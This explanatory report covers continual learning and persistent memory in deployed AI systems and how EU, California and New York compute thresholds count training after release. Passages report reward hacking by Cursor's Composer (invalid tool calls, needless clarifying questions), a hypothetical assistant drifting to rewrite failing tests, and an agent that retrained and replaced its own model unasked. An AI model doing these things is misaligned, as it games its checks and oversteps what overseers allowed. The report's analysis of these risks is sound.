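# Continual learning and persistent memory after AI compute thresholds are assessed

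## What is a compute threshold, and when does a deployed AI system keep learning?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies extra duties to an AI model or its developer. The European Union and California each have one. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, and the figure is normally settled by the time the model is on sale. Many AI systems keep changing after people start using them. Some build up notes about their users, developers retrain others on feedback, and researchers are working on models that would keep adjusting themselves while in use. This kind of change is usually called "continual learning", though specialists disagree about how much the term covers.

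### Weights, training and FLOP

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The model takes in text as tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones), uses the weights to do a series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. California's *SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful models, similarly defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

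Training sets the model's weights. The computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction with the actual next token, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They then usually fine-tune the model, which means adjusting the same weights further on a smaller, more selective set of data, for instance so that it refuses to write malware.

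Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference in *Training Compute Thresholds* with an Nvidia A100 processor, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

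People estimate compute with a rule of thumb rather than by counting each operation. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so using a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training includes that forward pass and adds a backward pass to trace the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP, because for each weight the computer has to work out both how that weight should change and how much error to pass back to the earlier parts of the network. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

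The European Commission (2025) gives developers the training half of this rule in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model with 1.54 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens of text, comes to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Developers may also estimate computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission estimates about 10^23 FLOP for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second.

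For a larger model with 100 billion parameters, training passes 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Generating a thousand-token answer with the finished model takes around 2 × 10^14 FLOP, excluding the compute used to read the question, so about fifty billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run.

### The two thresholds

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text current to July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk". California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Training the 1.54-billion-parameter model in the Commission's example took about one-sixtieth of the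 European threshold and about one six-hundredth of the Californian one.

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a training run of 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million in 2024, and $70 million for 10^26. They assume a low rental price for chips and leave out salaries and any computation beyond the main training run.

A model that crosses a compute threshold is not necessarily dangerous, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do and a rougher one to the harm it might cause. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use the count as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That closer look is largely testing, and the results describe the model as it was when it was tested.

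### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), University of Oxford researcher Fazl Barez explains that developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing a model means that the developer stops adjusting its weights, so conversations with users don't change them.

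A developer can still replace a frozen model with a new version. Barez's running example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Programmers use it for months while its developer collects their feedback, trains and tests a second version, and releases it in place of the first. But the training happens away from the users, and each version stays the same while people are using it.

A snapshot evaluation tests one fixed version of a system, and people take the result to hold after release. Suppose that in March testers send CodeBot two thousand requests for malware and it refuses all but three. That result is useful information about June only if CodeBot would still respond to the same requests with the same probabilities, as it would if neither its weights nor anything else that shapes its answers had changed. In Barez's schematic version, a government institute receives model M, tests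 it and writes a report on it, and the public then gets M. If the weights change during deployment, the public gets M′, then M″, while the report still describes M. This can happen even if nobody attacked the model and the testers made no mistakes.

Freezing keeps a sound test from going out of date, but it does not make a test sound, because testers can only sample the requests that users might send.

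### Four ways to build the same coding assistant

A model with fixed weights can still answer the same question differently, because its answer also depends on the text that accompanies the question. The model computes outputs from inputs, while the system is the model together with the interface, files, tools and settings around it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by where their adaptation takes place, into a frozen baseline and three levels of continual learning above it.

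Take a team of programmers who write dates with the year first. CodeBot writes them with the month first, and somebody corrects it.

A **frozen** system handles each request independently. The correction has no effect on the next answer, and the system puts the month first again, however many times the team complains. Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" strictly, for a system in which nothing adapts, even within one conversation. More commonly, a "frozen model" is one with fixed weights, which can still be part of a system that adapts.

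**In-context.** The system keeps the conversation so far in the context window, the text the model can take in at once. The correction is part of that text, so the system gets the dates right for the rest of the session. When the programmer opens a new session the next morning, the window is empty and the system gets the dates wrong again.

**Storage-based.** CodeBot writes a line in a file saying that this team puts the year first, and loads the file at the start of each session. This is persistent memory: information that a system stores outside its weights and can use in later sessions. The weights stay as they were on release day. Chatbot memory features are also storage-based, as are systems that search a collection of documents or save instructions for their own later use. If the line is wrong, the team can open the file and delete it.

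In **weight-based** learning, CodeBot is trained a little further on each suggestion that a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects. After enough of this training, it writes the year first without loading a note, so there is no line to delete. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this level "parameter-based" and also include systems that change their own architecture, such as how several models connect to one another.

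One product can combine these. Memory and weight updates can also be private to one customer or pooled across all customers. If they are pooled, one team's corrections can change the code that CodeBot writes for other customers.

The scheme excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and the release of a new version by a developer, because neither is continuous or automatic. This distinction is likely to be less clear in practice. If a developer retrained CodeBot every week on users' reactions, each update would formally be a new version, but to users the process would look much like weight-based learning.

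### A disagreement over the term

In a January 2026 essay, Barez reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights. He excludes memory and document retrieval, where in his view the system is only looking something up. He draws this distinction because a harmful document can be deleted from storage, while there is no reliable way to remove harm from the weights. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, count memory and even the context window as continual learning because, like weight changes, they break the assumption that a system gives the same distribution of answers to the same question no matter who asks it or when.

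The narrow sense is useful for identifying changes that are hard to reverse. The broad sense is more useful here because thresholds and evaluations describe a system at one moment, and it covers the changes that can make an old test result misleading. In the rest of this report, "continual learning" means any process by which a deployed system's behaviour adapts to its experience, whether through context, stored memory or weights. "Weight-based learning" refers only to changes in the weights.

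### The state of a system, in symbols

Pacchiardi and colleagues also offer a notation that covers every level at once. Number a system's sessions *s* and the turns within a session *t*. After each turn the system has an internal state, $z_{s,t}$, which takes in everything about it that could affect the next answer: the conversation so far, the stored memories, the weights, the settings. On each turn the system receives an input *x*, produces an output *y* and gets some feedback *r* from its surroundings, such as a programmer's correction or an error message. An update mechanism then turns the old state into a new one. With the letter *U* for that mechanism, one turn looks like this:

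$$y_{s,t} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t-1},\, x_{s,t}), \qquad z_{s,t} = U(z_{s,t-1},\, x_{s,t},\, y_{s,t},\, r_{s,t})$$

The left-hand expression means that the system draws its output at random from a probability distribution that depends on both the current state and the question. The right-hand expression describes how the state is updated, which is the learning. The update may also involve chance, but the equation leaves this out for simplicity. In a strictly frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, $z_{0,0}$, so the distribution depends only on the question. In-context learning changes the part of *z* that holds the conversation, storage-based learning changes the part that holds the memories, and weight-based learning changes the weights.

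Copies of CodeBot that are identical when they leave the developer will diverge, because different customers give them different inputs and feedback. The process can also form a feedback loop, because the output *y* helps determine the next input *x*. For example, CodeBot proposes a design, the programmer builds on it, and the proposal then influences the programmer's next request. An agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering, can choose its next input directly by deciding which file to open or which tool to run.

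### Capability, disposition and goal drift

The full state is far too large to inspect, and two systems' states cannot be compared. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it in a "behavioural profile", much as psychologists describe a person by traits rather than life history. The profile has two kinds of entry.

A capability is something a system can do, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program. A disposition, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call a "propensity", is what a system tends to do under given conditions, such as refusing to exploit the flaw when an anonymous user asks. The two can change separately. In Barez's hypothetical cases, CodeBot gains capability by learning attack techniques from security researchers with honest purposes. Its disposition also changes as it comes to refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate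 reason and are happier when it complies. This second change could occur without CodeBot learning any new skills. A system's trajectory is the path its capabilities and dispositions take as it learns.

Much of what a system learns changes neither. The note about dates is factual knowledge, which Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from the profile, along with the system's tools and permissions. A stored password or a new permission to delete files may still greatly affect what the system does on a given day.

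Goal drift is a gradual move away from the objective that people gave a system or trained it to pursue. Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot to repair a faulty program until it passes its tests, without changing the tests. Over a long job, CodeBot begins by repairing the program, later loosens a test or two, and ends by rewriting whichever tests fail. This is goal drift even if CodeBot is still as good at programming as it was at the start. It would not be drift if the programmer changed the instruction halfway through and CodeBot followed the new one, or if CodeBot failed to finish because it had become worse at programming. The term applies whether or not a system wants anything. Observers identify drift by comparing the system's behavior with its objective over a long enough period to tell a trend from an isolated lapse.

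## Which AI systems change after release, and how?

As of December 2026, most AI systems that change after release do so through persistent memory, while their weights stay fixed. At least one company, the coding-tool maker Cursor, has retrained models several times a day on its customers' reactions. Models that alter their own weights while people use them are still a research topic. Changes to a model's weights are usually harder to inspect and reverse than changes to its memory.

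### Chatbot memory

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduces a 2026 version of the feature, the original system wrote "saved memories" during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember something. These memories went stale because nothing updated them.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version builds on that process. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. An email from a stranger could therefore contribute to what ChatGPT remembers about its recipient.

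One of OpenAI's examples, a trip to Singapore, shows how the system records and uses memories. Suppose a user mentions in May that they will travel there for work in July, without asking ChatGPT to remember it. The background process later reviews the chat and records the trip. It has already learned from other conversations that the user photographs wildlife, needs strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. When the user opens a new chat and asks for help with the trip, the system places the relevant memories in the context window along with the question.

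In OpenAI's demonstration, the model with memory suggests a Singapore itinerary that sets aside a day for a bird park and a night safari, and it treats air conditioning as a requirement for the hotel. Without memory, it suggests the standard sights and food halls. After July, the background process updates the note to record that the trip is over. Otherwise, a user back home who asked for a takeaway that was still open might get a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

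Users can review a summary of these memories, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. OpenAI suggests asking the model for more detail, but this is a weaker check than opening a file because the model generates its answer and may leave something out. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI admits users can't see everything the new system holds. In the original version of ChatGPT's memory, deleting a chat didn't delete the memories drawn from it, and users had to delete those separately, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

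### Notes that agents write for themselves

Agents that carry out long jobs store instructions and working methods as well as facts about a person. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how close weight-based learning may be, describes the main techniques. Coding agents load a file of standing instructions, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. "Skills" are folders of instructions and resources that an agent opens when a task needs them. If a job outgrows the context window, compaction replaces the record of hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens. Developers have also trained agents to edit their own context. In Context-Folding, an agent opens a branch for a subtask and collapses it into a short summary at the end, which cuts the active context to about a tenth of its former size.

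People write some of these files, and agents write others. In one test in *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, the agent completes two basic tasks, writes a short summary of the skills it used, and then attempts a harder task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of office work, reports that the developers of two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, set the rules for how memories and skills work, and that the agents can choose which experience to keep within those rules.

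A compaction summary is harder to check than a file of notes, because the reader has to notice what is missing. If a summary of CodeBot's morning leaves out the instruction not to change the tests, CodeBot works without that instruction in the afternoon.

Personal agents combine these techniques in products that run continuously. OpenAI unveiled its version, Dots, in September 2026. Each Dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The user can reach the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it carries context between them. It keeps working after the user leaves but asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal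 agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Meta's competing agent is called Muse. In October the company announced a model for personal and professional agents. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits "Active Memory" and "Active Focus" with keeping track of what matters to the user. Users can't learn from these product names what the agent stores or for how long.

A Dot must keep some record outside a single conversation, because it can carry a job from Slack to Teams. Files left on its cloud computer, such as a half-finished spreadsheet or a script, could also shape its later work, even if no one thinks of them as memory.

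### How much do systems learn from stored experience?

A system that keeps a record of its past work doesn't necessarily get better at it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six series of problems in which the early ones contain clues to the later ones. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so remembering how the database works helps its score. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

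A strong model could score well on such problems without learning anything along the way. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues run each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate a "normalised gain":

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with experience}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh start}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh start}}}$$

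Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If the maximum is 1, a system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

No system did much better. The best result, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window and no special memory system.

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
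|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
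| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for notepads and playbooks, but less clearly for retrieval. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history, and both estimates have wide margins of error. Systems commonly persisted in early mistakes despite feedback, drew general rules from coincidences, and kept using facts that had expired. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the best at applying old knowledge in a changed environment, but it adapted less well to what was new there.

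The series contain tens of problems, far fewer than an agent might handle in a year at work, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, used newer models. Its 120 tasks each consist of five linked assignments from a real occupation, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments. The highest rate of completing all five assignments in a task was 23.3%. When agents got feedback on a failed attempt and one chance to revise it, the median system's completion rate rose by 5.3 percentage points. It is unclear how much of that gain came from learning, because a second attempt can help even an agent that remembers nothing. The unlocking rule also lowers the scores, because an agent that fails the first assignment cannot attempt the other four.

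Two more benchmarks from 2026 examine what kind of learning takes place. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues test whether agents can reuse experience without interference from irrelevant memories. They order tasks in controlled sequences across coding, research and language reasoning, according to a summary in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can do more than repeat a new fact, for example by dropping the belief that the fact replaces and combining the fact with what it already knew.

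All of these benchmarks measure improvement. A mistaken note can change what an agent does without improving its performance, so low scores are not evidence that memory has no effect on behaviour.

### Cursor's retraining on live use

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the company began training Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. It used reinforcement learning, a method that gives each action a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward actions more likely.

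Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training discourages the model from making suggestions when *p* is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

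Cursor's method for training Tab, its code-suggestion model, needs data from the current version. Once the weights change, suggestions from the old version no longer show how the new one behaves, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. In 2025 this cycle took one and a half to two hours, and Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored fewer.

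Cursor later applied a similar process to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests that the new version is not significantly worse, and releases it. The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the retrained model, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error, but they can accumulate quickly when the process runs several times a day.

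A model that keeps training after release can also accumulate mistakes. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, including behaviour that earns it without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases. In one, Cursor was training Composer, which calls tools to do things such as read files, and at first threw out any training example that contained an invalid call. On a task it would probably fail, Composer could therefore avoid the risk of a negative reward by making an invalid call, so training taught it to do this on hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

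The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour was often reasonable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer got no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary ones. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

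Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because people with real work to do reject results that a simulated test might accept. They say each hack therefore shows developers a problem to fix. This is true of hacks that annoy users, but users may also reward behaviour that is bad for them, which contributed to the problems with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

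Users can't inspect or delete what Composer has learned from them. Cursor could go back to an earlier version, but would lose everything the model had learned since then, good and bad. Customers share what the model learns, but Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give it many diverging models to track.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Cursor trains on very large batches from many users. Learning from one user's experience as it arrives is harder, largely because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns something new can abruptly lose what it had learned before. Researchers first showed the effect in 1989, in networks that learned tasks one after another.

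Training a network on new skills can erase old ones, because the network spreads its knowledge over many weights and uses the same weights for different things. Suppose CodeBot writes good Python, and its developer trains it further only on Rust, another programming language. Each training step moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on Rust. The data contains no Python, so damage to CodeBot's Python doesn't increase that error, and after enough steps the skill may be gone.

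Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, or by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. They can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of new ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares this to adding sticky notes to a cookbook. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. The added weights are easy to remove together, but they suit small adjustments better than large new skills.

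### Models that update their own weights

Several research groups are trying to make this kind of learning automatic. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training examples from a new passage, such as a list of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes the model on those examples, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing the text again. If the answers improve, the program trains the model to write more examples of that kind. The model gradually gets better at producing material it can learn from, but this doesn't in itself prevent forgetting.

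Google's Titans design, published at the end of 2024, instead adds a small memory network to the main model, and this network goes on training while the model is in use. As *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains, the memory network learns to associate pairs of internal signals called keys and values. For each new stretch of text, it predicts the value from the key. If the prediction is badly wrong, the text counts as surprising and the network's weights change a lot. If the prediction is close, they barely move. In symbols:

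$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

$M$ is the memory network's weights, $x_t$ is the new text and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The gradient, $\nabla\ell$, is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the update subtracts it to move the weights the opposite way. $S$ is the size and direction of the change, and it includes a fraction $\eta_t$ of the previous change so that a surprising piece of text also affects how the network stores the text that follows. The step size is $\theta_t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of old memory that fades. To recall something, the model passes a query through the memory network and adds the result to its input.

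The same researchers then proposed Nested Learning, which applies the idea to much more of the model. Their design, Hope, fills the gap between the short-lived context window and the fixed weights with a chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. Each block adds up changes to its weights while it processes a chunk of text, then applies them all at the end. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. New material mostly alters the fast blocks, and the slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier.

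In one experiment, models learned two rarely written languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text supplied during use. A standard model forgot much of its Manchu once it started learning Kalamang. A version of Hope with blocks that update at three speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. Hope also answered questions about texts of ten million tokens with over 90% accuracy, after fine-tuning for that test. On short texts, however, standard models still recalled details better.

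The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. By the European Commission's formula, that took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He added that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

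Cost is another obstacle. Companies keep chatbots cheap by processing many users' requests together through one set of weights, which is less efficient if every user's weights are different. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates that many people share, or custom models for businesses willing to pay. When weights change during use, the operator can discard the changes at the end of the session or save them for the next one.

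In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Ge Liu gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and graded answers, and let it run itself. The model identified the causes of its errors and edited its weights directly, without the usual training procedure. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points and never fell during a run of eight sessions. The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself, restoring over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. Within one family of models, only the largest could do any of this, while smaller ones either made no edits or made edits that broke them.

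A model with the right access may not need a special method to change after release. In experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent with a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being asked.

### Has anyone released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use?

According to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), as of December 2025 no lab had released a model that updates itself from ordinary use in the way a brain does. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, knew of chatbot memory and Cursor's work on Tab but counted neither. His statement still appears to be true in December 2026, as no such release has come to light. Recent research also treats fixed weights as normal. All 17 set-ups in *Continual Learning Exam* had fixed weights, and Ge Liu's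 paper assumes that developers train a model once and then freeze it.

Composer comes closest to an exception. It is a specialised product, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has made public. If Cursor retrains this version as it did Composer 1.5, a descendant of a general-purpose model is already learning from everyday use. Cursor still runs each update and tests the result before users get it.

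## Do legal compute thresholds count or follow learning after release?

California's law counts most of the training that developers do after release, and the European Commission interprets the EU's AI Act the same way. This training usually uses too little compute to put a model over either threshold, and saving memories adds nothing to the total because it doesn't change the model's weights. Developers whose models are already over a threshold have further duties when those models change, but they mostly decide for themselves whether a change is big enough to trigger those duties.

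Counting later learning toward a compute threshold is different from requiring the developer to check how that learning changes the model. Suppose CodeBot's developer trains it to just below the threshold, releases it, and continues training it on customers' reactions. Whether the AI Act's extra duties ever apply may then depend on whether the later computation adds to the total. If CodeBot was already well above the threshold at release, the total hardly matters, and the more important question is whether the developer has to test the changed model and report the results.

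### What the EU counts

Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model but does not specify when training ends. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, comes closest to a definition. It covers computation used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the long first run on general data), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning.

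A developer could read this to mean that compute used after release doesn't count toward the total. But the recital says only that the total "includes" these things, so it could include others. Also, recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all computation that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular anything that directly contributes to changing its weights. The guidelines also advise developers whose estimate is below 10^25 to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life in case it reaches that threshold, which implies that counting continues after release.

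On this reading, CodeBot could become a model with systemic risk through learning alone, years after going on sale. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of finding out that it will. If CodeBot learns at a steady rate, the developer might be able to predict the date well in advance.

The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that relied on the recital would therefore risk a fine. The 18 July 2025 version of the guidelines still appears to be current, although the Commission has said it will review them as technology and markets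 change.

The Commission's AI Office has since published answers to common questions, including how duties change when one company modifies another's model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. It plans to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. The office and companies may therefore settle disagreements about which compute to count in private, without a court ruling on recital 111.

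The detailed counting rules were written for conventional training, and some are an awkward fit for a system that learns from its own use. Developers may leave out computation spent on testing or on training a separate reward model, which scores another model's answers. But they must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data they throw away. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100.

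When CodeBot's answers to customers become its training data, they look a lot like those samples. But CodeBot produced them to serve customers, and the guidelines don't cover data with two purposes. Whether the compute used to produce these answers counts could make a large difference to the total.

### When does a changed model become a new one?

The AI Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its provider. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The compute count therefore carries over from one update to the next, and a provider cannot reset it to zero by renaming a retrained CodeBot.

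This also means that a provider's retraining never produces a new model in the Commission's sense, however much it changes the old one. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft and notes that the draft would have allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model, an idea the Commission dropped from the final version.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the EU AI Act, and the European Commission applies this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. A model released in early 2025 would apparently still qualify for the 2027 deadline even if its provider had retrained it every day since.

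A different rule applies if another company, which the Commission calls a downstream modifier, does the training. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. The rule is meant for companies like Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

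Many developers don't publish how much computation they used. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP.

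It can be unclear who has modified a model, for example when a customer supplies the training data but the developer runs the training on its own servers and keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor. If CodeBot learned from one customer's programmers in this way, the learning would probably count as the developer's own work.

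A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold takes on duties for the modification only, such as documenting the changes and the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

A modifier that stays below the threshold has none of these duties. The original provider's risk duties continue, but the modifier does not have to tell the provider about the change, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The original provider may therefore be expected to manage risks from versions of its model that it has never seen. This is likely to be the usual situation, since the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold.

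### What California and New York count

California's SB 53 is clearer about later training. Its compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The clause doesn't mention deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the total as cumulative. Cursor trains Composer by reinforcement learning, which the clause lists, so this kind of training would count if the base model were large enough.

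The statute doesn't define "material," so a developer might say that each of its daily updates is too small to be material and leave them all out. The phrase "other material modifications" makes that hard to argue, since it suggests that the legislators already regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material.

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, enough computing power of their own to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model with modest computing power seems to fall outside the law, regardless of how the fine-tuning changes the model.

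New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now works in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments repeal the original article and replace it with a new one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). They were meant to align the law with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

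New York's final RAISE Act uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the Act leaves out "distilled" models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one), which the original bill covered. The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

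### How long would it take to learn past a threshold?

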